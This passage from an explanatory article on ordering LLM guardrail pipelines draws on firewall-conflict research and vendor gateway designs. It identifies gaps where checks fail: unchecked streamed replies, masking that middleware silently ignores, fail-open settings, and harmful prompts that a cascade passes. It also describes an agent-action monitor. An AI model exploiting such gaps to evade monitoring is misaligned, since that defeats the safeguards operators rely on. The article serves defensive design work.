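That decision requires knowing what the rules are for. Yuan and colleagues classify shadowing as an error but generalization and correlation only as warnings, because administrators often use those two deliberately to write exceptions. Hu and colleagues add that large firewalls often contain old rules written by several people, and the current administrator may not know what they intended. The program can detect that rules 2 and 5 conflict over office A's name lookups, but it can't determine whether the company wants to allow those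 lookups.

### Several firewalls in a row

Large networks often have several firewalls on the same path. A packet has to pass all of them, so together they follow the any-block rule. If two firewalls don't alter packets or keep track of earlier ones, swapping them cannot change whether a packet arrives, though it can change how far an unwanted packet gets before a firewall blocks it.

For a packet travelling towards its destination, the firewall it meets first is upstream and the later one is downstream. Al-Shaer and colleagues again define four conflicts:

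- **Shadowing:** the upstream firewall blocks traffic that the downstream one would allow.
- **Spuriousness:** the upstream firewall allows traffic that the downstream one blocks.
- **Redundancy:** both firewalls block the same traffic.
- **Correlation:** the rules partly overlap, which can cause both shadowing and spuriousness.

Shadowing between firewalls has a similar effect to double-blocking, in that a harmless packet fails to arrive even though the firewall meant to judge it would have let it through. But in shadowing, the upstream firewall would have blocked the packet even on its own, whereas in double-blocking one stage reacts to another's block or rewriting. Yuan and colleagues treat a shadowed "allow" rule as an error because somebody explicitly wrote it to let that traffic in.

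Spuriousness is the counterpart of a gap, but it is often intentional. Companies commonly put public web and email servers between two firewalls, with stricter rules on the inner one. The outer firewall then has to admit traffic that the inner one must stop, and this traffic can reach anything between the two. In a guardrail pipeline, the model sits between the checks and is exposed in the same way, for example to personal data that GOV.UK Chat's pattern check misses.

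A gap opens when traffic can avoid the downstream check. Yuan and colleagues describe networks with several routes to the same destination, where one route blocks a packet and another lets it through. A routing change can then expose the network even if the rules stay the same. The gateways that skip output checks for streamed replies create the same problem.

Alfaro and colleagues propose a simple way to distribute rules among the firewalls on a path. An "allow" rule goes on every firewall, since any one of them could stop the packet, and a "deny" rule goes only on the firewall nearest the source. This prevents all conflicts between firewalls but gives up the backup that a second "deny" rule would provide. They acknowledge that some administrators repeat "deny" rules on purpose. A repeated rule can also serve as an alarm, because if it blocks a packet, an earlier firewall must have failed.

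A repeated fixed rule gives the same verdict on the same text, but a second scorer or judge may catch a harmful request that the first one missed. A builder who removed every overlap between imperfect guardrails would lose this protection.

### Rewriting the rules so that order no longer matters

Rewriting the list so that no two rules overlap also removes order conflicts. Each packet then matches at most one rule, and the rules can stand in any order. Cuppens and colleagues do this by removing from each rule the packets that other rules already cover. If nothing remains of a rule, their program deletes it and reports whether it was shadowed or redundant.

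With the five-rule list, the program first compares rules that have different actions. It removes office A's name lookups to network X from rule 5, because rule 2 already denies them. It then subtracts rule 3 from rule 4. Nothing is left, so the program deletes rule 4 and reports that the rule was shadowed.

Next the program compares rules with the same action. Rule 2 covers rule 1, so it deletes rule 1 as redundant. It also removes from rule 5 the mail that rule 3 already allows. Rules 2 and 3 don't change, and rule 5 now allows everything from office A except name lookups to network X and mail to network Y.

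Cuppens and colleagues prove that the new list makes the same decision as the original for every packet, so it also preserves the original's mistakes. Office A can still send mail to section 1 of network Y, and the rule meant to prevent this is no longer in the list. An administrator should read the report on shadowed rules and correct the original list before accepting the rewritten one.

The other cost is length. Most rule formats cannot express "everything except", so rule 5 has to become several rules. Even if a single field can hold a value such as "anywhere but network X", five rules are needed:

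- other protocols to anywhere;
- TCP to anywhere but network Y;
- TCP to network Y on any port but 25;
- UDP to anywhere but network X;
- UDP to network X on any port but 53.

The original five rules have become seven. In the worst case, *n* rules with *p* fields grow to

(*pⁿ* − 1) / (*p* − 1)

rules. With five fields, five rules could become 781, and ten could become about 2.4 million. Cuppens and colleagues report that their experiments, which used simulated rule lists, stayed very far from this limit. They expect the same in practice, because usually only the source and destination addresses partly overlap, and the program deletes some rules along the way.

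Hu and colleagues keep the overlapping rules and reorder them instead. For each segment with a conflict, they determine which action should apply, based on the risk to the network and the purpose of the rules. A program then searches for an order that produces as many of these actions as possible. This keeps the list short, but order still matters, so a later edit can introduce a new conflict.

### How common configuration errors are

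Firewall rules are sensitive, so studies of real ones are rare. The best known are two surveys by Avishai Wool, a computer security researcher at Tel Aviv University. In the first, published in 2004, Wool checked 37 rule lists from one manufacturer's firewalls for 12 kinds of error. According to Yuan and colleagues, every firewall had at least one of these errors, and all but one had several.

Wool repeated the survey in *Firewall Configuration Errors Revisited* (2009), using 84 rule lists he collected between 2003 and 2005, 54 from Check Point firewalls and 30 from Cisco ones. He looked for 36 kinds of error, all breaches of widely accepted practice. In 42% of the firewalls, outside traffic could reach Microsoft file and printer sharing services, a common target of worms. More than 60% had a rule that allowed any service to any destination. The median number of errors was 14 for the Check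 Point firewalls and 6 for the Cisco ones.

More complex configurations had more errors. For Check Point firewalls, Wool measures complexity as

*FC* = (rules × interfaces) + objects,

where interfaces are the firewall's network connections, and objects are the computers and networks defined for use in its rules. For Cisco firewalls, he uses the number of lines in the configuration file minus 50. Across both makes, the number of errors was roughly

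8 log₁₀(*FC*) − 10.

This gives about 6 errors at a complexity of 100 and 14 at 1,000, so a tenfold increase in complexity goes with eight more errors. The relationship does not prove that complexity causes the errors. Although Wool counts each kind of error at most once per firewall, a longer rule list has more chances to contain each kind.

The sample also came only from organisations that had bought software to audit their firewalls, and Wool notes that some bought it because their rules had become hard to manage. The survey may therefore overstate how common errors were at the time.

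More importantly for the question of order, Wool counted risky permissions, not conflicts between rules. A risky permission can result from a shadowed "deny" rule or from a decision to allow too much. His surveys show that administrators often got fixed rules wrong, but not how often order was the reason.

In an experiment by Al-Shaer and colleagues, twelve network administrators wrote rules to meet a given security policy, once for a single firewall and once for a network with three firewalls. The researchers then calculated the share of rules with conflicts.

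| Experience | One firewall | Three firewalls |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 8% | 18% |
| Intermediate | 13% | 26% |
| Beginner | 27% | 39% |

Moving to three firewalls raised the share at every level and more than doubled it for the experts. The average task also grew from 40 rules to 90, so the number of firewalls may not explain the whole increase. With only twelve participants, the exact percentages are uncertain. The percentages also count redundant rules, which don't change the firewall's decisions.

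Wool recommends several small firewalls over one large one, with each dedicated to one part of the network. This doesn't conflict with the result above, because each firewall handles separate traffic. Stacked guardrails are closer to the three-firewall exercise, since the same request passes through several of them.

Later evidence is thinner. Zaliva cites research suggesting that about 15% of the rules in real firewalls might be redundant. For *Classification and Analysis of Communication Protection Policy Anomalies* (2017), Valenza, Basile and colleagues asked administrators to configure encrypted connections in a sample network. The administrators introduced several kinds of conflict, including some between different security technologies. This was again an exercise, so it did not measure errors in live systems. The paper notes that industrial tools have seldom adopted such analysis methods,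 and it names one exception, that some Cisco routers detect Al-Shaer's conflicts.

### Which guardrails allow exact analysis

The analysis used for firewall rules also works on keyword lists. Suppose the fast filter in the running example blocks requests containing "malware", and a developer later adds a rule that allows requests containing "malware removal". Every request with the longer phrase also contains the shorter one. If the block comes first and the filter stops at the first match, the block shadows the exception, and people who ask about malware removal still get a refusal.

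Putting the exception first fixes this, but the filter then passes every request that contains "malware removal", including harmful ones. If the "allow" rule also ends the whole run, the judge never receives those requests. The analysis can identify exactly which texts the exception covers, but the developer has to decide whether the exception is too broad.

Rules about structured data are even closer to firewall rules. An agent's policy might allow or deny an action based on the user's role, the tool and the destination. A program can compare these fields one by one, and a builder can recheck the whole list after every change.

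A learned classifier has no such list of conditions. If its threshold is fixed, its match set is in principle every text that scores above the threshold, but nobody can list that set or calculate how it overlaps with another model's. The set may also depend on more than the request, since She and colleagues found that harmless documents next to a question can change a guardrail's verdict.

A single scorer with several thresholds is an exception. Suppose a first-match list has a rule that escalates requests scoring above 0.5, followed by a rule that blocks those above 0.9. Every score above 0.9 is also above 0.5, so the first rule shadows the second, and the pipeline escalates the most dangerous requests instead of blocking them. A builder can find this error without running the model.

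For two different scorers, or a scorer and a judge, the builder has to send sample requests through both and compare the verdicts. This can reveal a conflict but cannot prove that none exists. Even for fixed rules, the exact method works only if all the rules read the same text, so the comparison is invalid if a stage rewrites the request between two checks.

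## Ordering guardrails that rewrite the text

Under the any-block rule, two stages that only read the request can run in either order, as can two firewalls that leave packets unchanged. Each stage receives the same text either way, so the result is the same, apart from any randomness in a model judge. In the running example, the fast filter and the judge can therefore swap places, provided neither leaves behind something the other reads, such as a refusal message in the conversation.

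Stages can't be ordered freely when one of them rewrites the text. With the masker and the judge, for example, both stages take effect in either order, unlike in shadowing, but the judge receives placeholders if the masker runs first and names if the judge runs first.

### The read and write test

Network engineers have published a test for this kind of dependence. Company traffic often passes through a chain of network functions, such as a firewall, a monitor that counts packets and a load balancer that spreads traffic over several servers, and each function adds delay. To reduce the delay, Sun, Bi and colleagues (2017), in *NFP*, set out to run some of these functions at the same time, which is safe only if the result is the same as running them in sequence.

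They start with a table of eleven common functions. For each one, it records which parts of a packet the function reads or writes, whether it adds or removes headers, and whether it can drop the packet. A program then takes two functions in their intended order and compares every action of the earlier one with every action of the later one. For reads and writes of the same field, the rules are:

| Earlier function | Later function | Can they run at the same time? |
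|---|---|---|
| Reads | Reads | Yes |
| Reads | Writes | Yes, if each gets its own copy |
| Writes | Reads | No |
| Writes | Writes | Yes, if each gets its own copy and the later function's value prevails |

When a masker runs before a judge, the masker rewrites the text and the judge then reads it. Sun and colleagues reason that an operator who puts a function that writes before one that reads wants the later function to receive the changed value, so the two have to stay in sequence.

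When the pairs are weighted by how often companies deploy each function, 53.8% can run at the same time, and 41.5% can do so without extra copies.

Two functions that are safe to swap can also run at the same time, but the reverse isn't always true. A function that reads a field can run alongside a later one that writes it, because the copy preserves the original value for the function that reads. If the operator swaps the two, that function receives the new value instead. A swap is safe only if neither function writes anything that the other reads or writes.

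*ParaBox* (Zhang, Anwer and colleagues, 2017) applies a similar test to eight functions, and the results depend heavily on which function comes first. One of the eight, an address translator, replaces the addresses in a packet. Five of the other seven functions can run alongside it when it comes second, but none can when it comes first, because their rules may refer to the new addresses.

*ParaBox* also describes how an administrator can avoid the conflict by writing the firewall's rules for the original addresses, so that the firewall no longer depends on the translator's output. In a related approach, guardrail builders can write the judge's policy for the text it will receive. In the running example, the policy could state that a name placeholder stands for a real person. The judge could then block the humiliating post about a former colleague even after masking, although it still could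 not distinguish a private person from a head of government.

A network function can also affect a later one by dropping packets, even if it doesn't modify any. In *ParaBox*, a firewall must run before the intrusion detector, because the detector would otherwise report traffic that the firewall drops. Similarly, a guardrail that blocks a request changes what later stages count and log, even though it doesn't change the text.

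The percentages from networks are a poor guide to guardrails. Packets have separate fields, so two functions can often work on different ones, but most text guardrails read the same message, so a masker can affect nearly all of them. The test identifies only where order *could* change a result. How often the result actually changes depends on the requests and on how sensitive each guardrail is to the missing words.

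### Where to put the masker

Many of the 24 possible orders of the running example's input stages are equivalent. Only the masker changes the text, so if the other three stages have no side effects, the result depends only on which of them run before the masker. There are 2³ = 8 such sets, so there are at most eight different outcomes.

Four invented requests illustrate the choice for the filter and the judge:

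- **A harassing post.** The user wants to humiliate a former colleague, whom the request names. The judge would block it if it could read the name.
- **A fraudulent payment.** The user asks for a payment instruction to an account on the company's fraud list. Only the filter has this list.
- **A card question.** The user asks why a payment failed and includes the card number. The question is harmless, but the filter blocks anything that looks like a card number.
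- **Museum directions.** The user asks how to reach a museum and gives its street address. The judge's policy forbids helping people to find private homes. If the judge reads only a placeholder, it cannot rule out a private home and blocks the request.

| Order | Stages that read the original | Harmful requests that get through | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masker, filter, judge | Masker | Harassing post, fraudulent payment | Museum directions |
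| Filter, masker, judge | Filter, masker | Harassing post | Card question, museum directions |
| Filter, judge, masker | All three | None | Card question |

The last order gives the best verdicts here, but it sends every name, address and account number to the judge. This may be acceptable if the judge runs on the company's own servers, but if the judge is another company's service, the masker may be there to keep personal data away from such services. Running the judge and the masker at the same time on separate copies of the original text would save time but expose the same data.

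The builder can also change what the stages do instead of their order. If the filter blocks card numbers only to keep them from the model, the masker already does that job. Deleting the card-number pattern from the filter would let the card question through in all three orders. The fraud-list check still has to come before the masker, because the filter needs the real account number to compare against the list.

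### Opposite orders for requests and replies

A list of guardrails may run in one order on the request and in reverse order on the reply. WSO2's *Guardrail execution order* describes this design in the software company's AI gateway, which has two chains of policies. The proxy chain holds rules for the whole organisation, and the provider chain holds those for a particular model provider.

A request passes through the proxy chain and then the provider chain, each from first policy to last, before reaching the model. The reply returns in reverse, through the provider chain and then the proxy chain, each from last policy to first. WSO2 explains that the proxy chain wraps the provider chain on the way in, so the provider chain has to unwrap first on the way out.

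Running guardrails in reverse order on the reply suits actions that come in pairs. For example, a masker at the top of the list might replace names in the request with placeholders and restore the names in the reply. Because it runs first on the request and last on the reply, every other guardrail processes text with placeholders instead of those names.

The reversal causes trouble when a builder expects one order for both directions. Suppose the list contains a masker, which removes personal data from requests and replies, followed by an outside moderation service. The service receives masked requests, as intended, but it runs before the masker on replies. If the model has looked up a customer's address and included it in a reply, the service receives the address unmasked. Testing only requests would not reveal the problem. The builder could mask first in both directions by listing the masker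 both before and after the service.

The order is also uncertain for streamed replies. WSO2 says the proxy chain processes each piece before the provider chain does, which is the opposite of its order for whole replies. But the description of the accompanying diagram has the pieces passing through the policies in reverse. Builders who stream replies should test the order.

LangChain says that stacked guardrails "execute in order", but the order also depends on where each one attaches to the agent's run. Some run once before the agent starts or once after it finishes, and others run around every model call. In LangChain's layered example, one guardrail masks email addresses in the output of each model call, and a model-based safety check runs after the agent has finished. The safety check therefore receives the masked reply, and moving it up the list would not change this. The guide doesn't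 state whether guardrails at the same point run in reverse order when processing output, so this too needs a test.

NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, another toolkit, can plug into LangChain agents. According to NVIDIA's *Agent Middleware*, its input checks run before every model call and its output checks after every one. An agent that uses a tool calls the model at least twice for one request, so the full sequence is:

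1. input checks, first model call, output checks;
2. the tool;
3. input checks again, second model call, output checks again.

"Input" and "output" thus refer to a single model call, not the user's whole request. A masker among the input checks would run again after the tool runs, on a conversation that now includes the model's messages and the tool's results.

With this middleware, however, a masker would have no effect wherever it was placed. When a check returns rewritten text, the middleware treats the result as a pass and the agent continues with the original. NVIDIA did this deliberately, because changing the text could make the agent's internal state inconsistent. The masker works correctly and reports the change, but the model still receives the personal data. Sending a made-up name through the pipeline and recording what reaches the model would reveal the problem.

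### The fixed orders of two gateways

Some products fix the order themselves. Cloudera's *Comprehensive Guardrail run sequence* describes a sequence that the data-platform company's customers cannot rearrange. On the request, it runs as follows:

1. A content filter compares the text with keywords and patterns, so that it can stop malicious text at once.
2. A masker replaces personal data, so that none of it leaks to outside processing.
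3. The customer's own guardrails run.
4. A judge checks any new tool results for hidden instructions, an attack known as indirect prompt injection.
5. Another judge checks the meaning of the user's request, once for each new request.

After the model replies, the masker runs first again, then the customer's own guardrails, then the judges. One judge checks tool calls and another checks replies in ordinary language. Personal-data handling comes before the judges in both directions, so the output sequence is not the reverse of the input sequence.

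TrueFoundry's gateway separates guardrails that rewrite text from those that only check it. On a request, the gateway runs all the rewriting guardrails first and waits for them to finish, because their output is the model's input. It then sends the rewritten prompt to the model and starts the checks at the same time. If a check fails while the model is still running, the gateway cancels the model call, which saves time and some of the cost. On the reply, the gateway again rewrites first, then checks the final text.

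| Gateway | Order on the request | Order on the reply |
|---|---|---|
| WSO2 | As the builder lists the policies | The reverse |
| Cloudera | Filter, masker, custom guardrails, judges | Masker, custom guardrails, judges |
| TrueFoundry | All rewriting, then checks alongside the model | All rewriting, then checks |

In Cloudera's order, the filter reads the original text, so it could compare an account number with a fraud list. TrueFoundry's checks start only after the rewriting has finished, which suggests that they read the rewritten prompt. If so, an account number that the masker has replaced would no longer match the list. Neither order would let an input judge read the name in the invented harassing post.

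Cloudera's order gives the guardrails a second chance to catch a problem when they check the reply. Its masker can also restore the original values, and it does so before the output judge runs. The output judge would then read the post with the colleague's name in it, unlike the output check in the running example. The drawback is that the output judge receives the personal data that the masker kept from the input judge.

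Output judges can also conflict with tool calls. NVIDIA warns that a model's message is often empty when it calls a tool, because the instructions are in a different field. An output judge that reads only the message may flag the empty text as a violation and end the agent's run. NVIDIA suggests turning off output checks for agents that use tools, but this also leaves the final reply unchecked. Cloudera uses a separate judge for tool calls, so its output judge can skip them and still check ordinary replies.

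Both companies give sensible reasons for their orders, mainly speed, cost and privacy, but neither page reports a measurement of how the order affects miss rates or false refusals.

### Checking every pair of features

A builder who can choose the order of guardrails has to check each pair for conflicts. Email is a well-studied example of how many conflicts there may be. Robert Hall of AT&T Labs first published his study of email features in 2000. *A Case Study in Using ACL2 for Feature-Oriented Verification* (Fisler and Roberts, 2004) lists the ten features in his example: basic delivery, signing, signature checking, encryption, decryption, forwarding, anonymous remailing, automatic replies, filtering and mail hosting. Several of these rewrite the message.

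*Feature-Aware Verification* (2011) uses Hall's system as a test case and reports 27 interactions among its ten features, which form 45 pairs.

Li, Krishnamurthi and Fisler (2002), in *Verifying Cross-Cutting Features as Open Systems*, describe an interaction that depends on order. Forwarding does not interfere with encryption by itself, but if the system decrypts a message before forwarding it, the message goes back onto the network in readable form. Another interaction would be hard to fix by reordering. Anonymous remailing hides the sender's address, but if the sender has signed the message, the signature still reveals who wrote it. As with call screening and call forwarding, someone has to decide which feature should prevail.

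Hall found the interactions through simulation, which took a lot of human work. Li and colleagues automated part of the task. They described each feature as a set of states and transitions, and wrote down properties that should always hold, such as "an encrypted message never leaves in readable form". Their program then searched for violations and detected all ten of Hall's interactions that they tried to reproduce. This approach could also cover the fixed parts of a guardrail pipeline, such as a rule that no unmasked text reaches an outside service, but it could not predict a judge's verdict, because nobody can describe the judge's behaviour as a short list of states.

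A later version of the email example suggests where to look first. *Does Link Prediction Help Detect Feature Interactions in Software Product Lines (SPLs)?* (2020) uses seven optional features, which form 21 pairs, and ten of these pairs interact in unwanted ways. Encryption, which rewrites the message, is involved in five of the ten, more than any other feature, and forwarding is involved in four. This is one small system, but the result fits the read and write test, under which a stage that rewrites the text can conflict with every stage that reads it.

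### Rejecting incomplete combinations at startup

Some ordering rules are simple enough for software to enforce. NRT-Bench, the simulated nuclear control room that Lee and colleagues built, runs its ten optional guardrail layers in a fixed order. It checks a message's origin first, then authority and procedure. The lock that protects critical alarms comes after the safety adviser's veto and prevents anyone from switching off those alarms even if another agent overrides the veto.

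Some layers also need information that another part of the system produces. For example, the rule that two agents must agree on high-impact actions depends on a classifier that assigns each action a level of authority, because that level determines which actions count as high-impact. The simulator checks these dependencies when it starts and rejects the configuration with an error if one is missing.

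Without this check, a two-agent rule that never recognises a high-impact action would never block anything, yet might appear to be working. The check confirms only that the prerequisite is present and relies on the fixed order of the stages for the rest. In a pipeline where builders can rearrange the stages, a startup check would also have to confirm that the prerequisite runs earlier and that no stage in between rewrites its output.

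### Order effects when defences change the model

*Defenses at Odds* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured order effects directly, but only for defences that change the model's weights (the numbers set during training). It did not test guardrails that run while the model is in use.

The researchers tested six defences on six models. Two of the defences reduce harmful answers, two make the model forget chosen information, and two reduce social stereotypes. They applied two defences in succession, always with different aims, which gives 24 ordered pairings per model and 144 in all. They then measured how much of the first defence's benefit the second one undid. If *S*₀, *S*₁ and *S*₂ are the levels of the first risk at the start, after the first defence and after the second, this share is

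(*S*₂ − *S*₁) / (*S*₀ − *S*₁).

A value of 1 means the first risk has returned to its original level, and a negative value means the second defence reduced it further. Meng and colleagues count a conflict when the second defence reduces its own target risk but increases the first risk. They found conflicts in 57 of the 144 pairings. Conflicts were most common when a stereotype defence came first (30 of 48 pairings), followed by safety (18 of 48) and privacy (9 of 48).

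Reversing the order of two defences could also change the result. On a small Llama model, a privacy defence undid 31% of the benefit of an earlier safety defence. When the safety defence came second, it slightly strengthened the privacy defence, with a value of −0.058. The two figures measure different protections, so they don't show which order produced the safer model overall. The effect of other pairings depended on the model. One privacy defence undid 70% of an earlier safety defence's benefit on a small Gemma model, but made a larger Gemma model safer still.

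The researchers trained each combination only once, and they caution that the counts do not estimate how often the same pairings would conflict in repeated runs.

The figure of 57 in 144 is also weak evidence of how often run-time guardrails conflict, because the mechanism is different. In the cases that Meng and colleagues examined more closely, the second defence often pushed the model's internal activity in the opposite direction from the first, and so weakened what the first had taught it. A masker cannot weaken a judge in this way, because it changes only the text that the judge reads. The judge would still block the original request. A similar experiment on run-time guardrails would keep the stages and requests fixed and vary only the order. Lee and colleagues did not vary the order of the layers in NRT-Bench.

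## Deciding when a verdict ends the run, repeats a check or escalates

After ordering the stages, a builder still has to decide what follows each verdict. A block can stop the request, send it to another guardrail or just be logged. A pass can lead to the next stage or straight to the model. These choices change a pipeline's error rates even if the guardrails, their thresholds and their order stay the same.

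### The same two guardrails in four systems

LiteLLM's *Policy Flow Builder* describes a tool for making these choices in the LiteLLM gateway. Under the gateway's simple policy, all guardrails run in parallel and any failure blocks the request. The flow builder runs them in sequence instead. For each step, an administrator chooses what happens if the guardrail passes the request and what happens if it fails it:

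- **Next step:** go on to the next guardrail.
- **Allow:** end the run and let the request proceed.
- **Block:** end the run and stop the request.
- **Custom response:** return a message written by the administrator instead of the standard block.

Suppose the fast filter from the running example runs before the judge, and the judge's verdict is final whenever the judge runs. A pass from the filter can lead to "next step" or "allow", and a block can lead to "next step" or "block", which gives four possible systems. The rates below assume that the two stages make mistakes independently, which may not be true of real guardrails.

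| After a filter pass | After a filter block | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests refused | Harmless requests the judge reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next step | Block | 98% | 6.9% | 98% |
| Next step | Next step | 90% | 5% | 100% |
| Allow | Block | 80% | 2% | 0% |
| Allow | Next step | 72% | 0.1% | 2% |

The top row shows the any-block rule. A harmful request gets through only if both stages miss it, which happens 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% of the time. Both stages pass 0.98 × 0.95 = 93.1% of harmless requests, so the pipeline refuses the other 6.9%.

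In the bottom row, the pipeline refuses a request only if both stages block it, so it catches 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of harmful requests and refuses 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.1% of harmless ones. In each of the middle rows, either the filter runs on every request without affecting the outcome, or the judge never runs.

LiteLLM recommends the bottom arrangement as a "fallback", in which a stricter filter runs only if a light one fails the request. A pass from the light filter ends the run, so the pipeline cannot catch more than that filter does, however strict the second one is. In the running example, the pipeline catches less than either guardrail alone. The fallback does produce fewer false refusals and far fewer calls to the judge. If one request in a hundred were harmful, the judge would run on about 3% of all requests, compared with 97% under the any-block rule.

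A fallback protects well only if the first stage rarely misses a harmful request, even if that means many false alarms. If the filter caught 99% of harmful requests and flagged 10% of harmless ones, the pair would catch 89.1% of the harmful requests and refuse 0.5% of the harmless ones. AI companies build their cascades on filters with so few misses.

"Allow" also skips later stages that are unrelated to the verdict. If the masker comes after the filter and the filter's pass leads to "allow", names and account numbers reach the model unmasked. LiteLLM's example avoids this by masking first, then continuing to a check for prompt attacks. A separate setting controls whether the check receives the masked text.

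### Retrying the same guardrail

An administrator can also list the same guardrail twice, so that it runs again if the first attempt fails. LiteLLM suggests this for temporary faults such as timeouts and rate limits. In its example, the request is blocked only if both attempts fail.

For the fast filter, the effect of a retry depends on whether its answers vary. If each attempt were independent, the filter would have to block a harmful request twice to stop it, so the catch rate would fall from 80% to 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, and the false refusal rate would fall from 2% to 0.04%. If the answers never vary, as with a filter that compares text with fixed patterns, the rates stay at 80% and 2%, and the second attempt only adds delay. A model judge may give different answers to the same text, so a retried judge would catch between 81% and 90%.

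The loss arises because the retry treats errors and blocks alike. Retrying after a timeout makes sense because a timeout gives no information about the request. A block is already a verdict, so retrying only gives the request another chance to pass. Each step in LiteLLM's flow builder has one setting for a pass and one for a failure, but none for an error, although its test tool reports all three outcomes separately. With a separate setting for errors, an administrator could retry after errors and accept every block, and the filter would still catch about 80% whether or not its answers varied.

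The same confusion can arise between programs. When Amazon's guardrail service blocks a request, LiteLLM normally returns HTTP 400, the web's code for a faulty request. It returns the same code when the service cannot scan an attachment. A client program that resends after every error would therefore resend blocked requests too.

LiteLLM can also return a block as HTTP 200, the code for success, with the refusal text in place of the model's reply. This keeps some chat interfaces from breaking. In one of LiteLLM's examples, the refusal also carries the marker of a normally completed reply, so a client that relies on the status code and the marker would count the block as an answer. In another mode of the same connection, the marker shows that a content filter caused the block.

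### When a guardrail gives no verdict

A guardrail that times out or crashes leaves the pipeline without a verdict. The pipeline can fail open, which lets the request through, or fail closed, which stops it. TrueFoundry combines this choice with the response to violations in three settings:

| Setting | After a violation | After an error |
|---|---|---|
| Enforce | Block | Block |
| Enforce But Ignore On Error | Block | Let through |
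| Audit | Let through and log | Let through |

The company advises customers to start with Audit, which shows what a guardrail would catch without affecting users. They can then move to the middle setting, which keeps the application running during an outage at the guardrail's provider, and to Enforce if they need strict compliance.

LiteLLM's connection to Amazon's service fails closed, so a request fails if the service is unreachable. In the mode that returns scores, LiteLLM also blocks a request if the service returns an incomplete list of the personal data it found. A partial result is easy to mistake for a clean one because the missing part may contain the violation.

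The safer choice depends on the rule that combines the verdicts. The table shows what would happen in the running example while the judge is down and the filter still works.

| Pipeline | Judge fails open | Judge fails closed |
|---|---|---|
| Any-block rule | Catches 80%, refuses 2% of harmless requests | Refuses everything |
| Fallback to the judge | Catches nothing, refuses nothing | Catches 80%, refuses 2% of harmless requests |

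Under the any-block rule, if the judge fails open, the filter's verdict still applies, but if it fails closed, every request is blocked. In the fallback, the judge sees only requests that the filter has flagged, so failing open releases all of them, while failing closed keeps them blocked. TrueFoundry's middle setting is therefore a reasonable compromise for one check among several under the any-block rule, but a poor one for the last check in a cascade.

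Judge errors often come together, in an outage or under heavy load, and during those minutes the figures in the table apply to every request. Average error rates understate this effect. If the judge failed on a random 1% of requests under the any-block rule, failing open would lower the catch rate only from 98% to 97.8%, and failing closed would raise the false refusal rate from 6.9% to 7.8%.

### Checks that finish after the model has started

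A check that runs alongside the model call can block a request after the call has already started. If the gateway holds the reply until the check finishes, as LiteLLM's does, the operator still pays for the call, but the user never sees the blocked reply.

TrueFoundry's documentation is less clear about streamed replies. It says that input checks run while the model is working and don't delay the first text, but elsewhere it says that input guardrails always run before the request goes to the model, whether or not the reply is streamed. If the checks do run alongside the model, a user might read the beginning of a reply before the input check fails. The gateway applies no output guardrails to streamed replies, so no later check would stop that text. A builder can find out which happens by sending a forbidden request through a deliberately slow check and watching what the user receives.

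Cancelling a model call also cannot undo an action the agent has already taken, such as sending an email or deleting a table. TrueFoundry therefore waits for every check to pass before it runs a tool, and it repeats the checks for each tool call.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on one of its models, describes a monitor that checks an agent's written reasoning, actions and conversation while the agent works. It looks for behaviour outside the user's instructions, such as deleting something without being asked, and can pause or end the conversation if it detects something serious. OpenAI acknowledges that harmful actions can occur before the monitor intervenes. For some API requests, the monitor can only send an alert, because nothing links separate requests into one conversation that it could pause.

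For some higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds a check that can pause a reply partway through. Small classifiers read the model's activations, the internal values it computes while generating text. If the classifiers detect signs that harmful content may be coming, the system stops sending text while a separate check decides whether to block the rest of the reply or resume it. Most users never experience a pause, but when one happens, the user has already received the text before it.

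### Escalating only the uncertain cases

A scorer can have two thresholds. The pipeline passes requests that score below the lower threshold, blocks those above the upper one and escalates those in between to a stronger check. Builders choose this arrangement because most requests are easy to classify, so running the stronger check on all of them would waste compute.

The miss rate of such a cascade has two parts:

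miss rate = *a* + *b* × *m*

Here *a* is the share of harmful requests that score below the lower threshold, *b* is the share that falls in the uncertain band, and *m* is the stronger check's miss rate on the requests it receives. Suppose the scorer in the running example puts 15% of harmful requests below the band and 30% inside it, and the judge misses 10% of those it reads. The pipeline then misses 15% + (30% × 10%) = 18% of harmful requests. Even a perfect judge would leave 15% missed, because requests that score below the band never reach it.

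The false refusal rate is calculated the same way. If 1% of harmless requests score above the band, 9% fall inside it, and the judge blocks 5% of those, the pipeline refuses 1% + 0.45%, or about 1.5%, of harmless requests. The judge can correct only the false alarms that fall inside the band.

### GuardChain: confident mistakes

Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, built and tested a cascade of this kind, called GuardChain. A pattern filter runs first. Then LightGBM, a classifier built from many small decision trees, runs on an ordinary processor and scores the text by how often certain words and letter sequences occur. GuardChain blocks prompts that score above 0.65, passes those that score below 0.35, and sends the rest to Mamba-130M, a small neural language model that runs on a graphics processor (GPU).

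The researchers combined nine public collections of harmful and harmless prompts and tested the pipeline on three sets. The first set contained familiar prompts, drawn from the same collections as the training data. The second contained the same prompts with altered spelling. The third contained unfamiliar prompts from five collections kept out of LightGBM's training.

The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the catch rate with the share of blocks that are correct. A perfect guardrail scores 1.

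| Prompts | LightGBM alone | Mamba alone | Patterns and LightGBM | All three stages | Share that reached Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.968 | 0.960 | 0.909 | 0.911 | 1.9% |
| Altered spelling | 0.948 | 0.927 | 0.942 | 0.942 | 3.8% |
| Unfamiliar | 0.412 | 0.981 | 0.435 | 0.573 | 20.3% |

On familiar prompts, the full cascade did worse than either of its classifiers alone. The pattern filter decided about 18% of these prompts before they reached LightGBM, and it is the only stage that the two-stage version adds to LightGBM. Its early verdicts probably explain the drop. If so, the pipeline lost about six points of F1 because a lightweight first stage ended the run too readily, before the stronger stages could correct its mistakes.

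Unfamiliar prompts exposed the opposite weakness. LightGBM gives almost no weight to words absent from its training data, so it can score a new kind of harmful prompt as safe. The test contained 3,196 harmful prompts, and Majhi and colleagues report that 2,307 of them, or 72.2%, received a confident "safe" and bypassed the band. They also report that Mamba recovered 397 "of these", which cannot be right because Mamba only receives prompts inside the band. The F1 scores fit a simpler reading, in which the first two stages missed 2,307 prompts, escalation recovered 397, and about 1,910, or 60% of all the harmful prompts, got through the whole cascade. When run alone, Mamba caught 97.5% of the harmful prompts, so nearly all of those 1,910 must never have reached it.

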